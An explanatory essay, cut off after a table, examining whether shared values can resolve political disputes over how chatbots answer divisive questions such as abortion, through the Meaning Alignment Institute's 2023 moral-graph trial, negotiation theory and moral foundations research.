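# Can shared values resolve political disputes over how AI should behave?

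## Positions, values and deadlock over what an AI should say

Political disputes over AI behavior are disagreements about what a chatbot or similar system should say or do on divisive issues such as abortion, guns or religion. In a typical example, a message from a 2023 trial with 500 Americans, a girl tells the chatbot that she is a Christian considering an abortion and asks what she should do. Some people want the chatbot to advise her against it, others want it to tell her that the choice is hers and explain where she can get care, and others want it to decline to answer. The Meaning Alignment Institute, the research group that ran the trial with funding from OpenAI, holds that people who disagree like this often share the values behind their views, so asking them about values can bring them together when asking how the chatbot should reply would not.

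Developers shape such replies mostly in a later stage of training, after the model has learned from a large body of text. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024), the paper on the trial, describes the main methods at the time. In the most popular, reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid workers compare possible replies, a second model learns to predict their judgments as a score, and the developer trains the chatbot to score well. In constitutional AI, the developer writes a short list of principles and has a language model use them to compare replies. Some developers have tried collecting these principles from the public through an online vote.

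Either way the developer ends up with one model and, on most questions, one pattern of reply for everybody who uses it. A company could in principle train a conservative chatbot and a progressive one. The aim in the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, the group's own account of the trial, is the reverse: a single model that works for Republicans and for Democrats, partly out of worry that rival versions would race each other to the bottom in marketing and politics. Separate chatbots would not end the abortion dispute in any case. A person who thinks abortion kills a child objects to a chatbot that helps somebody else's daughter get one, and a person who thinks the girl is entitled to decide objects to a chatbot that leans on her, whichever version either of them has on their own phone. (It is also unclear which version a Christian girl considering an abortion ought to get.)

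A position is what a person wants done or said on an issue, such as "the AI should advise against abortion." A value is something a person cares about for its own sake and uses to judge options. Klingefjord and colleagues, who take their definition from the philosopher Charles Taylor, give the example of someone choosing a restaurant in which to reconnect with a dear friend. She needs a place that is open, and she wants one intimate enough for the two of them to talk properly. Only the wish for intimacy counts as a value, because the restaurant being open is just a means to meeting there.

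Two sides are deadlocked when no rule for the AI's behavior is acceptable to both. They can want different replies without being deadlocked, since both might accept a rule under which the chatbot asks the girl what worries her and helps her think of people to talk to. Even in a deadlock, the company has to release something, and a chatbot that refuses to discuss abortion is also following a rule, possibly one that both sides dislike.

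Defusing a dispute can mean three things. Positions can move closer, as when someone who wanted the chatbot to argue against abortion comes to want it to lay out the options. Hostility can fall while both sides go on wanting what they wanted. Or both sides can accept a common rule while keeping their positions and perhaps their dislike of each other. These results are easy to confuse, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The Meaning Alignment Institute concedes that people will always disagree about exactly how a model should respond. It therefore hopes mainly for a common rule, since opponents who cannot agree on a reply may still agree on what the chatbot should consider when it replies.

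### What lies beneath a position

The idea that opponents have more in common than they appear to has a famous precedent in negotiation theory. In *Getting to Yes* (1981), Roger Fisher and William Ury separate positions from interests. A position is "something you have decided upon", and interests are what caused you to decide it (quoted in Carpenter Insights, 2013). The book describes interests as "needs, desires, concerns, and fears" (quoted on a University of Utah page on negotiation). Two sides that bargain over positions can hold out, give way or split the difference. If they learn why each side wants what it does, they may find an option that neither had proposed.

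LitCharts' study guide to *Getting to Yes* retells one of the book's examples, the dispute over the Sinai Peninsula. In 1978 Egypt wanted all of it back and Israel insisted on keeping some, so no line on the map could satisfy both. But Israel was worried about a build-up of Egyptian troops there, and Egypt wanted sovereignty. The settlement gave Egypt the land and kept its army out of much of it.

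People who think shared values can settle disputes over AI reason in the same way. For the girl's question, Klingefjord and colleagues describe what each political side might bring at four levels. The left might start with a preference for certain abortion policies, followed by the rule "pro-choice", then broad values such as freedom and agency, and finally a criterion that a trial participant gave, which is whether the chatbot can encourage the person to choose for herself without pushing an agenda. The right might start with a preference for the opposite policies, followed by a rule about following a religious leader's word, then the broad values of authority and tradition, and finally a criterion about helping the person find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. The two sides' policy preferences conflict, but their criteria don't, because a chatbot can leave the choice to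 the girl and also help her find an older person she trusts.

This is the claim at its most persuasive, but it has a gap. The conservative criteria in that comparison concern mentors and elders. None mentions the fetus, which most opponents of abortion would say the argument is about. Two sides can look close in their underlying values because the value that divides them was lost in the move from positions to values.

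Fisher and Ury's insight only partly applies to AI for other reasons too. Egypt and Israel could make a deal over the Sinai because they cared about different things that happened to be compatible. The claim about AI is that opponents care about the *same* thing, which is a stronger claim and sometimes a less helpful one. Two divorcing parents who each want the children more than anything else share a value and still go to court. Fisher and Ury also acknowledged that interests can conflict. *Negotiating Without Giving In* (Right Attitudes, 2021) quotes them as saying that shared and compatible interests lie behind opposed positions, "as well as conflicting ones". And the governments of Egypt and Israel were settling their own affairs, whereas two Americans who agree on a rule for a chatbot are deciding what it will tell a girl who took no part in the talks.

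Shared values can therefore defuse a dispute over the chatbot only if people's positions rest on their values, the two sides share the same values, and agreement on those values leads to at least one of the three results. Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold. Whether the second is met also depends on what counts as the same values.

### Four ways of sharing a value

Two people can share a value in four ways. They can use the same word for it, use the same criteria to apply it, give it the same weight against other values, or agree on its reach, meaning the people and cases it applies to.

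People can agree that a value matters and still disagree about what it means. Klingefjord and colleagues describe what three people who prize honesty might attend to. One watches for doubts about her own claim and for the limits of her methods. Another watches for phrasings the listener could misread and for chances to let the other person speak. The third relies partly on her body, noticing whether she feels constricted or settled as a sign of whether she means what she is saying. All three would choose "honesty" on a survey, but they would train rather different chatbots. Political disputes show the same pattern. Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, observe that opponents of affirmative action often invoke equality as vehemently as its supporters do. They also ask how a school should share out its computers fairly, and a parent could defend any of several answers. The school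 could give every pupil the same access, or it could give priority to the slowest learners because they have the most to catch up, to the slow learners who gain most from teaching at their own pace, or to the gifted pupils who will go on to write sophisticated programs.

Suppose two people agree on the criteria for a good reply when a girl asks a chatbot for advice. Both accept that respecting her autonomy means leaving the choice to her and pushing no agenda, and that good guidance means helping her find someone older and wiser. Then she adds that nobody in her family must know. One of them thinks that settles it, while the other wants the chatbot to gently press her to tell an aunt. They disagree about which criterion should carry more weight.

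People can even agree on how much a value matters and still disagree about whom or what it covers. Fiske and Tetlock write that most Americans take for granted that people owe compassion and protection to their fellow beings, yet there is "agonizing debate" over whether an owl or a two-month-old fetus is one of them. Two people could be equally convinced that protection from harm matters most and want opposite replies to the girl. Fiske and Tetlock explain such disagreements by tracing moral judgment to four basic ways of relating to others: sharing within a community, ranking by authority, keeping things even, and trading at a price. A culture has to add rules about when each one applies, to what and to whom, and people fight about these rules when a new case comes up.

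The four ways don't follow a fixed order, and real disputes often mix them. Fiske and Tetlock describe people who all accept one person, one vote, and agree that individuals should generally be free to spend their own money, but disagree over whether the wealthy may give large sums to candidates. This could be a dispute about reach (whether political equality covers influence over votes as well as the votes themselves) or about weight (how much equality matters against the freedom to spend), and the people in it may not know which. Even people who agreed on word, criteria, weight and reach could take different positions, because they could hold different beliefs about consequences. For example, they could disagree over whether naming a clinic in the first reply would calm a frightened girl or end the conversation.

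Researchers also differ on what it means for two people to have the same values. *A Unified Theory of Value Based Reasoning and Public Opinion* takes the definition most widely accepted in social psychology from Shalom Schwartz and Milton Rokeach. It defines values as abstract beliefs about desirable ends or conduct that hold across situations, guide judgment, and are ranked by personal importance. A psychologist using this definition would see an important difference between two people who rank the same values differently. Klingefjord and colleagues define a value by the criteria a person uses in a particular kind of choice. Their description of a value doesn't include its importance relative to the person's other values, and participants judge which value is wiser to act on in a separate step. Psychologists and the trial's designers could therefore interview the same two people and disagree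 about whether the two people's values differ.

### Weight in numbers

Weight is the easiest of the four to work through with arithmetic. In this invented example, two people agree on how well each of two replies to the girl serves autonomy and protecting life, on a scale from 0 to 10. Reply A gives her the facts and leaves the decision to her; it scores 8 on autonomy and 3 on protecting life. Reply B urges her to continue the pregnancy and lists sources of help; it scores 4 on autonomy and 8 on protecting life. Each person gives the two values weights that add up to 1, multiplies each score by the weight of its value, and prefers the reply with the higher total.

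If *w* is the weight on autonomy, reply A totals 8*w* + 3(1 − *w*), or 3 + 5*w*, and reply B totals 4*w* + 8(1 − *w*), or 8 − 4*w*. Someone who weights autonomy at 0.6 prefers A, by 6.0 to 5.6, while someone who weights it at 0.4 prefers B, by 6.4 to 5.0. The totals are equal when 9*w* = 5, so the preference switches at *w* = 5/9, or about 0.56.

Both people hold both values, and both would sincerely sign a statement that a chatbot should respect the girl's autonomy and protect life. Similarity in values is also a poor predictor of whether people want the same reply. People at 0.54 and 0.57 have nearly the same values but want opposite things from the chatbot, while people at 0.6 and 0.95 differ a great deal and want the same thing.

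This is not yet a deadlock, because A and B are not the only possible replies. Reply C lies halfway between them on both values. Reply D, a cleverer answer if anyone can write it, gives up a little on each side's favorite value and does well on both.

| Reply | Autonomy | Protecting life | Total for the person at 0.6 | Total for the person at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
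| C | 6 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| D | 6 | 7 | 6.4 | 6.6 |

If A, B and C are the only options, each person ranks the compromise second, and there is a deadlock only if one of them refuses to settle for it. The weights are not enough to predict whether either will refuse. If D is available, both prefer it to the other options, though neither has changed her mind about anything. D corresponds to the Sinai settlement. Whether an option like D exists depends on what a chatbot can say to the girl, and finding that two people share values does not create one.

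The same figures show why reach is a different problem from weight. Someone who thinks that protecting life covers the girl but not the fetus might give replies A and B an equal 7 on that value. Reply A then scores higher at any weight on autonomy above zero. At 0.4, the weight that led the other person to B, A scores 7.4 and B scores 5.8. These two people already agree about how much life matters, so discussing that further will not bring them together.

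### When values pull against each other

The arithmetic assumes that people will trade one value against another at some rate, and many refuse. Fiske and Tetlock call a comparison taboo when people feel that merely making it undermines what they are comparing. Someone asked to put a price on her children or her loyalty to her country finds the question offensive. A person who sees the protection of life this way cannot give it a weight such as 0.6. She may rank the replies by how well they protect life and consider autonomy only to break a tie. She would then choose B over D, and the reply that pleased both of the earlier people would not satisfy her. A company that published a rule with explicit weights for a girl's autonomy and a fetus's life would probably offend people on both sides. Fiske and Tetlock suspect that honestly explaining the trade-off is the least effective strategy for a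 decision-maker who wants social peace.

People who weigh their values against each other put very different amounts of effort into it, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock's value pluralism model offers an explanation. It starts from Rokeach's idea that the major political ideologies differ in how much they value freedom and equality. Democratic socialists prize both, laissez-faire capitalists prize freedom, communists prize equality, and fascists prize neither. Tetlock adds the assumption, from research on inconsistency, that people resolve conflicts between values in the easiest way that works. If one value is much stronger than the other, they can deny that the weaker one matters much or play up the importance of the stronger one. If the two are about equally strong, neither approach is convincing, and people have to do the harder work of separating a policy's effects on each value and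 finding a rule for cases where the values clash.

Tetlock (1984), in *Cognitive Style and Political Belief Systems in the British House of Commons*, tested this on confidential interviews that the political scientist Robert Putnam conducted in 1967. Coders scored ten passages from each of 89 members of parliament on a seven-point scale of "integrative complexity", which measures how many aspects of a problem a speaker distinguishes and how far the speaker connects them. The coders did not know the hypotheses or whose words they were reading. Under the model, moderate socialists should score highest because, according to Rokeach, they value freedom and equality about equally. They did score highest, followed by moderate conservatives. Extreme conservatives and extreme socialists scored lowest, with no significant difference between them. Because the study inferred the members' values from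 a theory about ideologies, the result is only indirect evidence that valuing freedom and equality about equally caused the higher scores.

*Integrative Complexity of Reasoning* (Koo and Min, 2001) came closer to the mechanism. It predicted how complex people's reasoning about a policy was from how important the two conflicting values were to them and how close the values were in importance. Whether someone was liberal or conservative added little to this prediction. A researcher writing in In-Mind also reports that his team's three studies, with more than 2,000 participants and a wide range of topics, found liberals and conservatives about equally complex. The earlier work had 307 participants in all and drew mostly on political elites. The newer finding casts doubt on the left-right pattern Tetlock set out to explain in 1984, but less on the idea that a person reasons harder about issues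 where her own values are evenly matched. In Koo and Min's second study, people also reached more integrative settlements in negotiation as their reasoning became more complex, so the people most likely to find something like reply D may be those who feel the conflict themselves.

In the model, a person who gives autonomy and life about the same weight will feel torn over the girl's question and look for a way to serve both. A person who puts nine-tenths of her weight on autonomy can deny that a life is at stake. She will then sound as if she does not value life at all, even if she would warmly affirm that value in a conversation where nothing depended on it. Campaigners on the two sides may therefore share more than their arguments suggest. But even if a patient interviewer gets such a person to acknowledge the value of life, it has only one-tenth of the weight, and she still prefers reply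 A, by 7.5 to 4.4.

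## The 2023 trial behind the claim

The Meaning Alignment Institute built a chatbot interviewer of this kind and in 2023 recruited 500 Americans to talk to it. The post *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* (Edelman and Klingefjord, 2023) described the design that August, before anyone had taken part. The institute reported its first results in October, and the paper by Klingefjord and colleagues followed in March 2024. The post discusses the kind of dispute the method cannot handle more openly than the paper does.

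### Why slogans do not count as values

The Meaning Alignment Institute argues that apparent disagreement over values is at least partly an illusion, starting from how surveys measure values. In the World Values Survey, for example, 60,000 people around the world say whether they agree with statements such as "We depend too much on science and not enough on faith." Their responses differ, but they aren't asked what they think faith or science makes possible in their lives. The institute suspects that answers to that question would overlap much more.

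Public votes on principles for AI have a different weakness, which is that they can favor principles too vague to guide a chatbot. In a 2023 exercise by researchers at the AI developer Anthropic, people voted on one another's suggestions for a chatbot's rules. Klingefjord and colleagues list "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing" among the suggestions that came out as shared values. Nearly anybody could vote for these, and a company that trained a chatbot on them would learn almost nothing about how to answer the girl.

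Klingefjord and colleagues instead look for a person's criteria by asking what she pays attention to when choosing. Someone deciding how to answer the girl might look for ways to empathize with her, or for mentors who could guide her. A criterion that is only a means to something else, such as a restaurant being open, doesn't count.

Klingefjord and colleagues also exclude ideological statements, such as "Abortion is murder" and "Defund the police". They call a statement ideological if it aims to justify one social or political arrangement over another. When a participant offers a slogan like these, the chatbot asks about a choice she has made and what she noticed while making it. Edelman and Klingefjord would handle what they call "bad values" the same way. With the right questions, someone who starts from white supremacy might arrive at "protecting my community", which he can endorse and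 a stranger can understand.

The institute acknowledges that some slogans have no value behind them. In such cases, according to a footnote in its first report, the chatbot tends to find something else that matters to the person. Klingefjord and colleagues add that people sometimes adopt an ideology because of peer pressure or because they enjoy sharing a cause. So a participant can end the interview by sincerely stating something she cares about that played no part in forming her position.

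The definition of a value also partly explains why values conflict less than slogans do. If a statement that condemns other people's conduct can't be a value, two people's lists of values will clash less often than their opinions. The interview may also help explain why the fetus is missing from the conservative criteria that Klingefjord and colleagues list for the girl's question. Participants could list the fetus as something to attend to, but the chatbot steers them toward their own past choices, where it may never come up.

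### From a conversation to a graph

The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a service that supplies participants for online studies, and matched the sample to the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might send to ChatGPT. The first was the Christian girl's question about abortion. The second came from a parent who asked how to make a 10-year-old behave when he spends all his time at the computer and won't do his homework. The third asked what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

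A chatbot running on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, asked participants what ChatGPT should consider in its response. Most began with a rule, a goal or a slogan. To go further, the chatbot could ask what they attended to in similar choices, what good their rule was meant to protect, when they had lived by the value themselves, or what someone they admired would notice. It then wrote a values card with a title, a one-line instruction and a short list of things to attend to. The "Inspiring Discipline" card, for example, lists examples of discipline that can inspire the user, role models, strategies, and the sense of achievement from disciplined action. Participants could ask for changes until they were satisfied, but the system offered them an existing card if theirs closely resembled it.

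Next, participants looked at cards from other people and chose the ones they thought ChatGPT would be wise to use for their question. They chose cards from people who had picked a different question about as often as cards from people who had picked the same one (38.3% against 38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards carry over to new situations. It could also mean that the cards are too general to address any particular question, since a card written for a question about rioters' weapons seemed to suit a question about a pregnant girl just as well.

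The researchers then asked which values were wiser, rather than which cards people liked best. They argue that an average of everyone's values would ignore people's different circumstances and discard what some have learned and others haven't. By their narrow definition, one value is wiser than another for a given situation if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other, because the new value clarifies what was important in the old one or balances it with something else.

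To make this concrete, GPT-4 looked for pairs of cards in which one might be a wiser version of the other. It wrote down what both were "really about" and what someone moving between them would have understood, and turned this into a story. In one, the narrator has forced himself through routines for years and feels exhausted. Then a chat with a friend about astronomy sends him off to read for hours, and he concludes that curiosity gets him the growth he had wanted from discipline. Each participant read three such stories, chosen to be close to her own concerns, and answered whether the person had become wiser. (A persuasive story might sway her, as the researchers acknowledge.)

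If enough participants agreed, the two cards got an arrow between them, labeled with a situation such as "when the user is in distress". The paper describes the requirement as a majority. The institute's online report describes a stricter rule, which also excludes an arrow if a substantial minority thinks it should point the other way or if the answers are too scattered. Neither rule requires a majority within each party. With 500 people judging three stories each, there are 1,500 judgments, or an average of at most 15 for each of the 100 arrows in the final graph.

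The researchers picked the winning cards with PageRank, the method Google's founders devised to rank web pages. A page ranks high if other high-ranking pages link to it, and here each arrow counts as a link to the wiser card. Edelman and Klingefjord explain the idea with three people. Alice thinks Betty's card is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's. Alice's vote can then count for Carla too, because Alice has in effect called Betty wise on this subject, which is a reason to trust Betty's choice. But Alice might prefer Betty's card to her own and still think Betty is wrong about Carla's, which Alice may never have seen. Klingefjord and colleagues found that the assumption that votes carry over seemed to hold for one step, and they say longer chains need more research.

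On the girl's question, this method favored a card called "Informed Autonomy". A language model identified 60 conversations in which participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and this card was the most common among them, appearing in about 13 (22%). As the researchers added more people's judgments, the card rose to the top by PageRank but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. They conclude that the process can identify expertise without anyone choosing the experts in advance. An opponent of abortion might object that "autonomy" is the other side's word, and ask why considering an abortion makes someone an expert while running a pregnancy support center apparently doesn't.

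### Four ways of removing a conflict

Klingefjord and colleagues give four reasons why their process could produce a coherent graph on a subject like abortion.

The interview can remove conflicts mainly because many of them involve a slogan on at least one side. The value behind the slogan may not conflict with the other person's value, so replacing the slogan with that value can remove the conflict.

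Other conflicts arise because people have different situations in mind. Someone who values frankness may be thinking of a friend who asked for advice, while someone who values gentleness may be thinking of a friend in tears. Both can be right if each value applies to its own situation, and the labels on the arrows distinguish the situations.

For conflicts that remain after that, the researchers look for a third value that both sides consider wiser than their own. It might show how to do both things at once, or get closer to what each side wanted. The institute reports many instances of this between Republicans and Democrats. It counted an instance when a Republican backed one card, a Democrat backed another, and both judged a third card wiser. One voter from each party was enough, so the finding shows that such cards exist, but not how much of either party they would satisfy.

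When none of this works, the researchers leave the conflict out. The graph then doesn't recommend either value over the other, and the model has to use its own discretion. Klingefjord and colleagues say they did this about 4% of the time. According to the institute's earlier report, they dropped 2 of 71 candidate arrows (just under 3%) because participants disagreed about the direction. The two figures evidently cover different sets, since the final graph has 100 arrows.

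Neither figure measures how often Americans' values conflict, though both make deep conflict look rare. GPT-4 only wrote stories about pairs of cards in which one looked like a possible improvement on the other, so two cards that simply opposed each other were unlikely to reach the voters. Most of the 3,570 possible pairs among the graph's 85 cards have no arrow. Many of these pairs are about different things. Participants saw no order between igniting a child's curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment, for example, because neither is a better way of doing the other. But a missing arrow between two cards on abortion could equally mean that participants were never asked to compare them.

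The graph also had only one small cycle, a loop in which each card is wiser than the next and the last is wiser than the first. Edelman and Klingefjord had expected cycles to be a sign of a dispute that one side must lose, because each group would push its own card upward. But they had also designed the process to filter out such disputes earlier. The interview collects personal values and leaves out a group's goals, the word "wise" discourages people from voting for their own interests, and the stories presuppose that a balance exists. They consider this filtering acceptable if most problems have a solution in which everybody wins. So the single cycle could mean that the disputes had such solutions, or that the filters kept out the ones that didn't.

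Most of the agreements the institute singles out are about how to talk to someone. Participants agreed that it is better to help a person who is confused about a choice engage with her confusion than to tell her to follow her intuition. They preferred help finding a mentor or exploring the options to a bulleted list of viewpoints, and thought help criticizing the viewpoints was better still. This is useful to developers, and a reply that followed it would probably be better than ChatGPT's at the time. But people on both sides of the abortion debate could accept all of it and still disagree about whether the chatbot should tell the girl where to find a clinic.

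### What participants reported

The median participant finished in 15 minutes. The figures below come from Klingefjord and colleagues, except the share of participants whose thinking became clearer, which comes from the Meaning Alignment Institute.

| What participants did or reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Reached a values card | 97% |
| Felt well represented by the process | 89.1% |
| Judged their card fairly placed in the graph | 89% |
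| Gained respect for the other participants | 75.2% |
| Found that the process clarified their thinking | 71% |
| Learned something about other people's values | 70.3% |

The 97% includes people who opened with slogans, among them a woman who told the chatbot that the girl would be committing murder and left with a card about religious adherence. People whose first answer seemed more ideological were no less likely to say that the values they submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about. Republicans endorsed their cards and found the process clarifying more than Democrats did, while Democrats gained more respect for others. This counts against the suspicion that the interview works only on people who already like this kind of conversation. It also makes it less likely that the interview talks conservatives out of their views, since they would presumably have noticed.

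For comparison, the researchers ran two votes about chatbot rules on Pol.is, a website where people submit statements and vote on each other's. Each had 300 participants, and one was about the girl's question. The interview process scored higher on every relevant survey question. But the two formats differ in many ways, and people may like spending 15 minutes with an attentive interviewer regardless of what they have in common with other participants.

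The institute's summary of the respect figure also goes further than its survey question. According to the summary, 75% of participants gained substantial respect "for those across the political divide", but the question was whether they had gained respect for other participants on seeing those participants' values. A Democrat could truthfully say yes while thinking mostly of other Democrats.

The finding that 89% judged their card fairly placed has a similar problem, because Klingefjord and colleagues describe it in two ways. According to the main text, they showed each participant her own card between two neighbors from the graph, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% agreed that their card's position was fair. According to an appendix, they asked people with a "less wise" card whether they endorsed the winning card over their own, and 89% of the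 time they did.

A woman whose card is about obeying scripture may find it fair that a card about personal conscience ranks above hers, because people voted that way, without thinking conscience the wiser guide. Her answer to the main text's version of the question is therefore weak evidence that she would accept a common rule. Only the appendix's version would show that she had come around to somebody else's value. The neighboring card also need not be the winner, which could be several arrows further up. The researchers probably asked only the question about fairness, since the appendix refers readers back to the main text for the figure and the abstract also describes the result as a judgment of fairness.

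### What the trial did not measure

Participants never saw the replies that their graph would produce. In the paper's example of such a reply, GPT-4 used the winning cards to answer a researcher playing a parent whose child refuses to take Ritalin. The obvious test of whether shared values can end a dispute over what a chatbot should say would be to ask the 500 participants to rate several answers to the girl, then check whether opponents and supporters of abortion approved of the same ones. Nobody did this, though it would have added fairly little to the trial's cost, since the researchers already had the cards, the participants and a model that could write the answers.

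The institute warned in its first report that participants had judged only the process, and that satisfaction would probably fall once moral graphs had consequences some people disliked. Klingefjord and colleagues write that a full test of legitimacy would have to include public opinion about the behavior of models trained on the graph. To train such a model, a developer would find the top card for each situation and have people or another model score replies by how well they follow it. Someone would therefore have to decide what following "Informed Autonomy" means when a frightened 16-year-old asks for a phone number, which the participants didn't vote on.

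The trial also doesn't show whether participants changed their positions, because the researchers report no measure of their views on abortion before and after. They balanced the sample by political affiliation, which is a rough substitute for views on abortion, since many Republicans support some access to it and some Democrats oppose it. Agreement between the parties is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between people who want opposite replies would be. All the participants were American, and Klingefjord and colleagues do not establish how the process would work in countries such as Nigeria or China.

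### Later work

In the 2024 paper, the team said it was already training a model on a new, larger moral graph and would soon know whether people preferred it. In *Wise AI*, a grant application on the funding site Manifund, Klingefjord promised an open model, a dataset, an academic paper and an evaluation by paid crowd workers. The project raised $5,550 there. His final report on the grant contains only a note that the funding was completed from other sources and a link to the Meaning Alignment Institute's blog. By then the plan was to use synthetic data, generated by a language model. The institute's list of projects, *Research Applications*, describes a large synthetic moral graph as work in progress. It also mentions an unfunded proposal to make a graph for the San Francisco housing policy debate, which could have tested the method on a dispute with winners and losers.

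In 2024, the Meaning Alignment Institute released *WiseLLama-8B*, a version of Meta's small Llama 3.1 model. It has no accompanying paper. Its developers collected and generated questions, some of them harmful, some about heavy subjects and some exploratory. For each question, a language model worked out what would be important to attend to and wrote a reply that took this into account. The developers then trained WiseLLama on the results. WiseLLama marks the parts of its replies that a particular value inspired, which makes it easier to check than most models. But a language model chose those values, so even if WiseLLama became very popular, that would not show whether Republicans and Democrats can agree on them.

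Since then the institute has widened its work beyond AI systems. In *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment*, Klingefjord, Edelman and Lowe (2025) propose to align companies, markets and governments with people's values too. They want to replace preferences and vague instructions with "thick models of value", structured descriptions that make it possible to distinguish an enduring value from an addiction or a political slogan. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) is a position paper that sets out the theory. Its more than 30 authors include the philosopher Iason Gabriel, whose earlier definition of values the 2024 paper had criticized as too vague to use.

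Since the trial, the idea that slogans hide values has gained academic supporters but little new evidence. The Meaning Alignment Institute's blog lists posts up to February 2026, and none of their titles mentions a second trial or a model trained on the first trial's graph. No independent group appears to have repeated the trial either.

### The claim as five premises

The trial shows that a chatbot can get people of both parties to endorse short descriptions of what they care about, and to agree fairly often on which description is wiser. Getting from there to the end of a dispute over the girl's question takes five premises:

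1. Values lie behind positions. People want the chatbot to argue against abortion, or to stay out of the decision, because of something they care about for its own sake, and the interview identifies that thing.
2. Opponents share these values, or can agree on a third value that is wiser than both.
3. The agreed wording means the same to everyone. When a pastor and a clinic volunteer both endorse a card about helping the girl find wise people to talk to, they have roughly the same people in mind.
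4. Agreement on a value settles behavior, so that people who accept the card would also pick out the same replies as good ones.
5. The parties then accept the result, including when the chatbot gives somebody else's daughter an answer they would not have given her.

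## Whether liberals and conservatives hold different moral values

Even if the interview in the 2023 trial gave every participant a true statement of what she cared about, opponents could agree on a rule for the chatbot only if those statements overlapped or both sides could accept a third value as wiser. Much of political psychology gives reason to doubt that either condition would hold. According to moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed, everyone has the same five basic moral concerns, but liberals and conservatives rely on them to different degrees. If that is right, the abortion dispute is about more than slogans, and better interviewing would only make the disagreement clearer.

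### Five foundations and a questionnaire

The five concerns, or foundations, are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (also called sanctity). Haidt's group traces each to a problem that human ancestors had to solve: protecting children, gaining from cooperation, holding a group together against its rivals, keeping a stable hierarchy, and avoiding parasites and contamination. People are born receptive to all five, and upbringing and culture affect how strongly each develops. The researchers call care and fairness "individualizing" because they protect individuals, and the other three "binding" because they hold groups together. Haidt also thinks people make moral judgments by quick intuition and look for reasons afterward.

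In *When morality opposes justice*, Haidt and Graham (2007) argued that liberals build their morality on care and fairness, while conservatives also use loyalty, authority and purity, and so have many concerns that liberals "simply do not recognize as moral concerns". When conservatives justify a policy by appeal to those three values, they wrote, liberals might as well be hearing about "theta waves".

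Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations*, reported four studies. They asked people how relevant concerns such as violence or loyalty were to their moral judgments, had them judge statements and scenarios, and asked how much money it would take for them to violate each foundation. They also counted foundation-related words in sermons from liberal and conservative churches. In all four studies, liberals relied more on care and fairness than on the other three foundations, while conservatives relied on all five more equally.

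Existing tests of moral competence covered mainly empathy and justice, so Graham, Nosek and colleagues (2011), in *Mapping the Moral Domain*, built the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to cover the rest. It has 30 items, six for each foundation. In one half, people rate how relevant a consideration is when they decide whether something is right or wrong, such as "Whether or not someone's action showed love for his or her country". In the other half they rate how far they agree with statements like these:

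| Foundation | Statement |
|---|---|
| Care | "Compassion for those who are suffering is the most crucial virtue." |
| Fairness | "Justice is the most important requirement for a society." |
| Loyalty | "I am proud of my country's history." |
| Authority | "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn." |
| Purity | "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue." |

A person's score on a foundation is the average of her six answers. Nothing prevents her from scoring high on all five.

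### The same words on both sides

In the 2009 results, liberals rated the binding foundations, which include loyalty and purity, lower than care and fairness but did not reject them. This already suggested a milder difference than if liberals did not see loyalty or purity as moral concerns at all. In that case, the two sides would not share values even in name.

Surveys by Jung and Clifford, in the online appendix to *Varieties of Values*, come closer to testing this. They asked Americans whether they agreed with statements expressing 21 values, including the five foundations, and how much their view of each statement was a matter of moral conviction. Among people who endorsed a value, Democrats and Republicans tended to moralize the same values more strongly, with a correlation of 0.77 across the 21 values. Care was the most moralized value in both pilot surveys, which had 791 and 1,105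 respondents.

The correlation is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. The list included having fun, being rich and seeking adventure, which few people of any party treat as moral matters, so some agreement was almost guaranteed. The correlation also covers only people who endorsed each value, so it doesn't reflect how many on each side rejected that value. The exceptions involve issues the parties dispute. Republicans moralized equality less than Democrats did, and moralized traditional family values, individualism and limited government more.

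J. Matias Kivikangas, a psychologist who has reviewed the research on moral foundations, writes in a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that people in almost all political groups agree that morality is above all about not harming others. A company could therefore write "the chatbot should care about the girl and avoid harming her" and expect nearly everyone to agree, but it would still have to decide whether that means giving her the number of a clinic.

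### How far apart the scores are

The review, *Moral foundations and political orientation* (Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues, 2021), is a meta-analysis, meaning it pools the results of many studies. It covers 89 samples with 33,804 people and, separately, 192,870 people who filled in the questionnaire on YourMorals.org, a website that supplied much of the theory's early evidence. The basic pattern held up, with conservatives scoring higher on loyalty, authority and purity, and liberals scoring higher on care and fairness.

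Young (2021), in *Do liberals and conservatives really have different moral foundations?*, a British Psychological Society report on the review, says the gaps between liberals and conservatives were about twice as large in the website data as in the independent samples. People who seek out a morality questionnaire probably have more interest in politics and more extreme views than average.

Castilla-Estévez (2026), in *Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA*, pooled 175 samples from outside the United States, with 96,851 people, and describes his results as quite similar to those of Kivikangas and colleagues. His correlations can be used to calculate how much the two sides overlap. People one standard deviation to the left of the political average are roughly moderate liberals, and people one standard deviation to the right are roughly moderate conservatives. The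 correlation between right-wing politics and authority is 0.388, so the two groups' average authority scores differ by twice that, or 0.776 standard deviations. Scores vary slightly less within each group than in the whole population, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.388²), or 0.922. The gap is therefore 0.776/0.922, or 0.84 within-group standard deviations.

If the scores follow bell curves, two groups that far apart overlap by about 67%. Pick one person at random from each group, and the one on the right will have the higher authority score about 72% of the time, compared with 50% if politics made no difference. The same calculation for the other foundations gives these results:

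| Foundation | Correlation with being on the right | Overlap of the two groups | How often the expected side scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.388 | 67% | 72% (right) |
| Purity | 0.364 | 70% | 71% (right) |
| Loyalty | 0.281 | 77% | 66% (right) |
| Fairness | −0.244 | 80% | 64% (left) |
| Care | −0.154 | 88% | 59% (left) |

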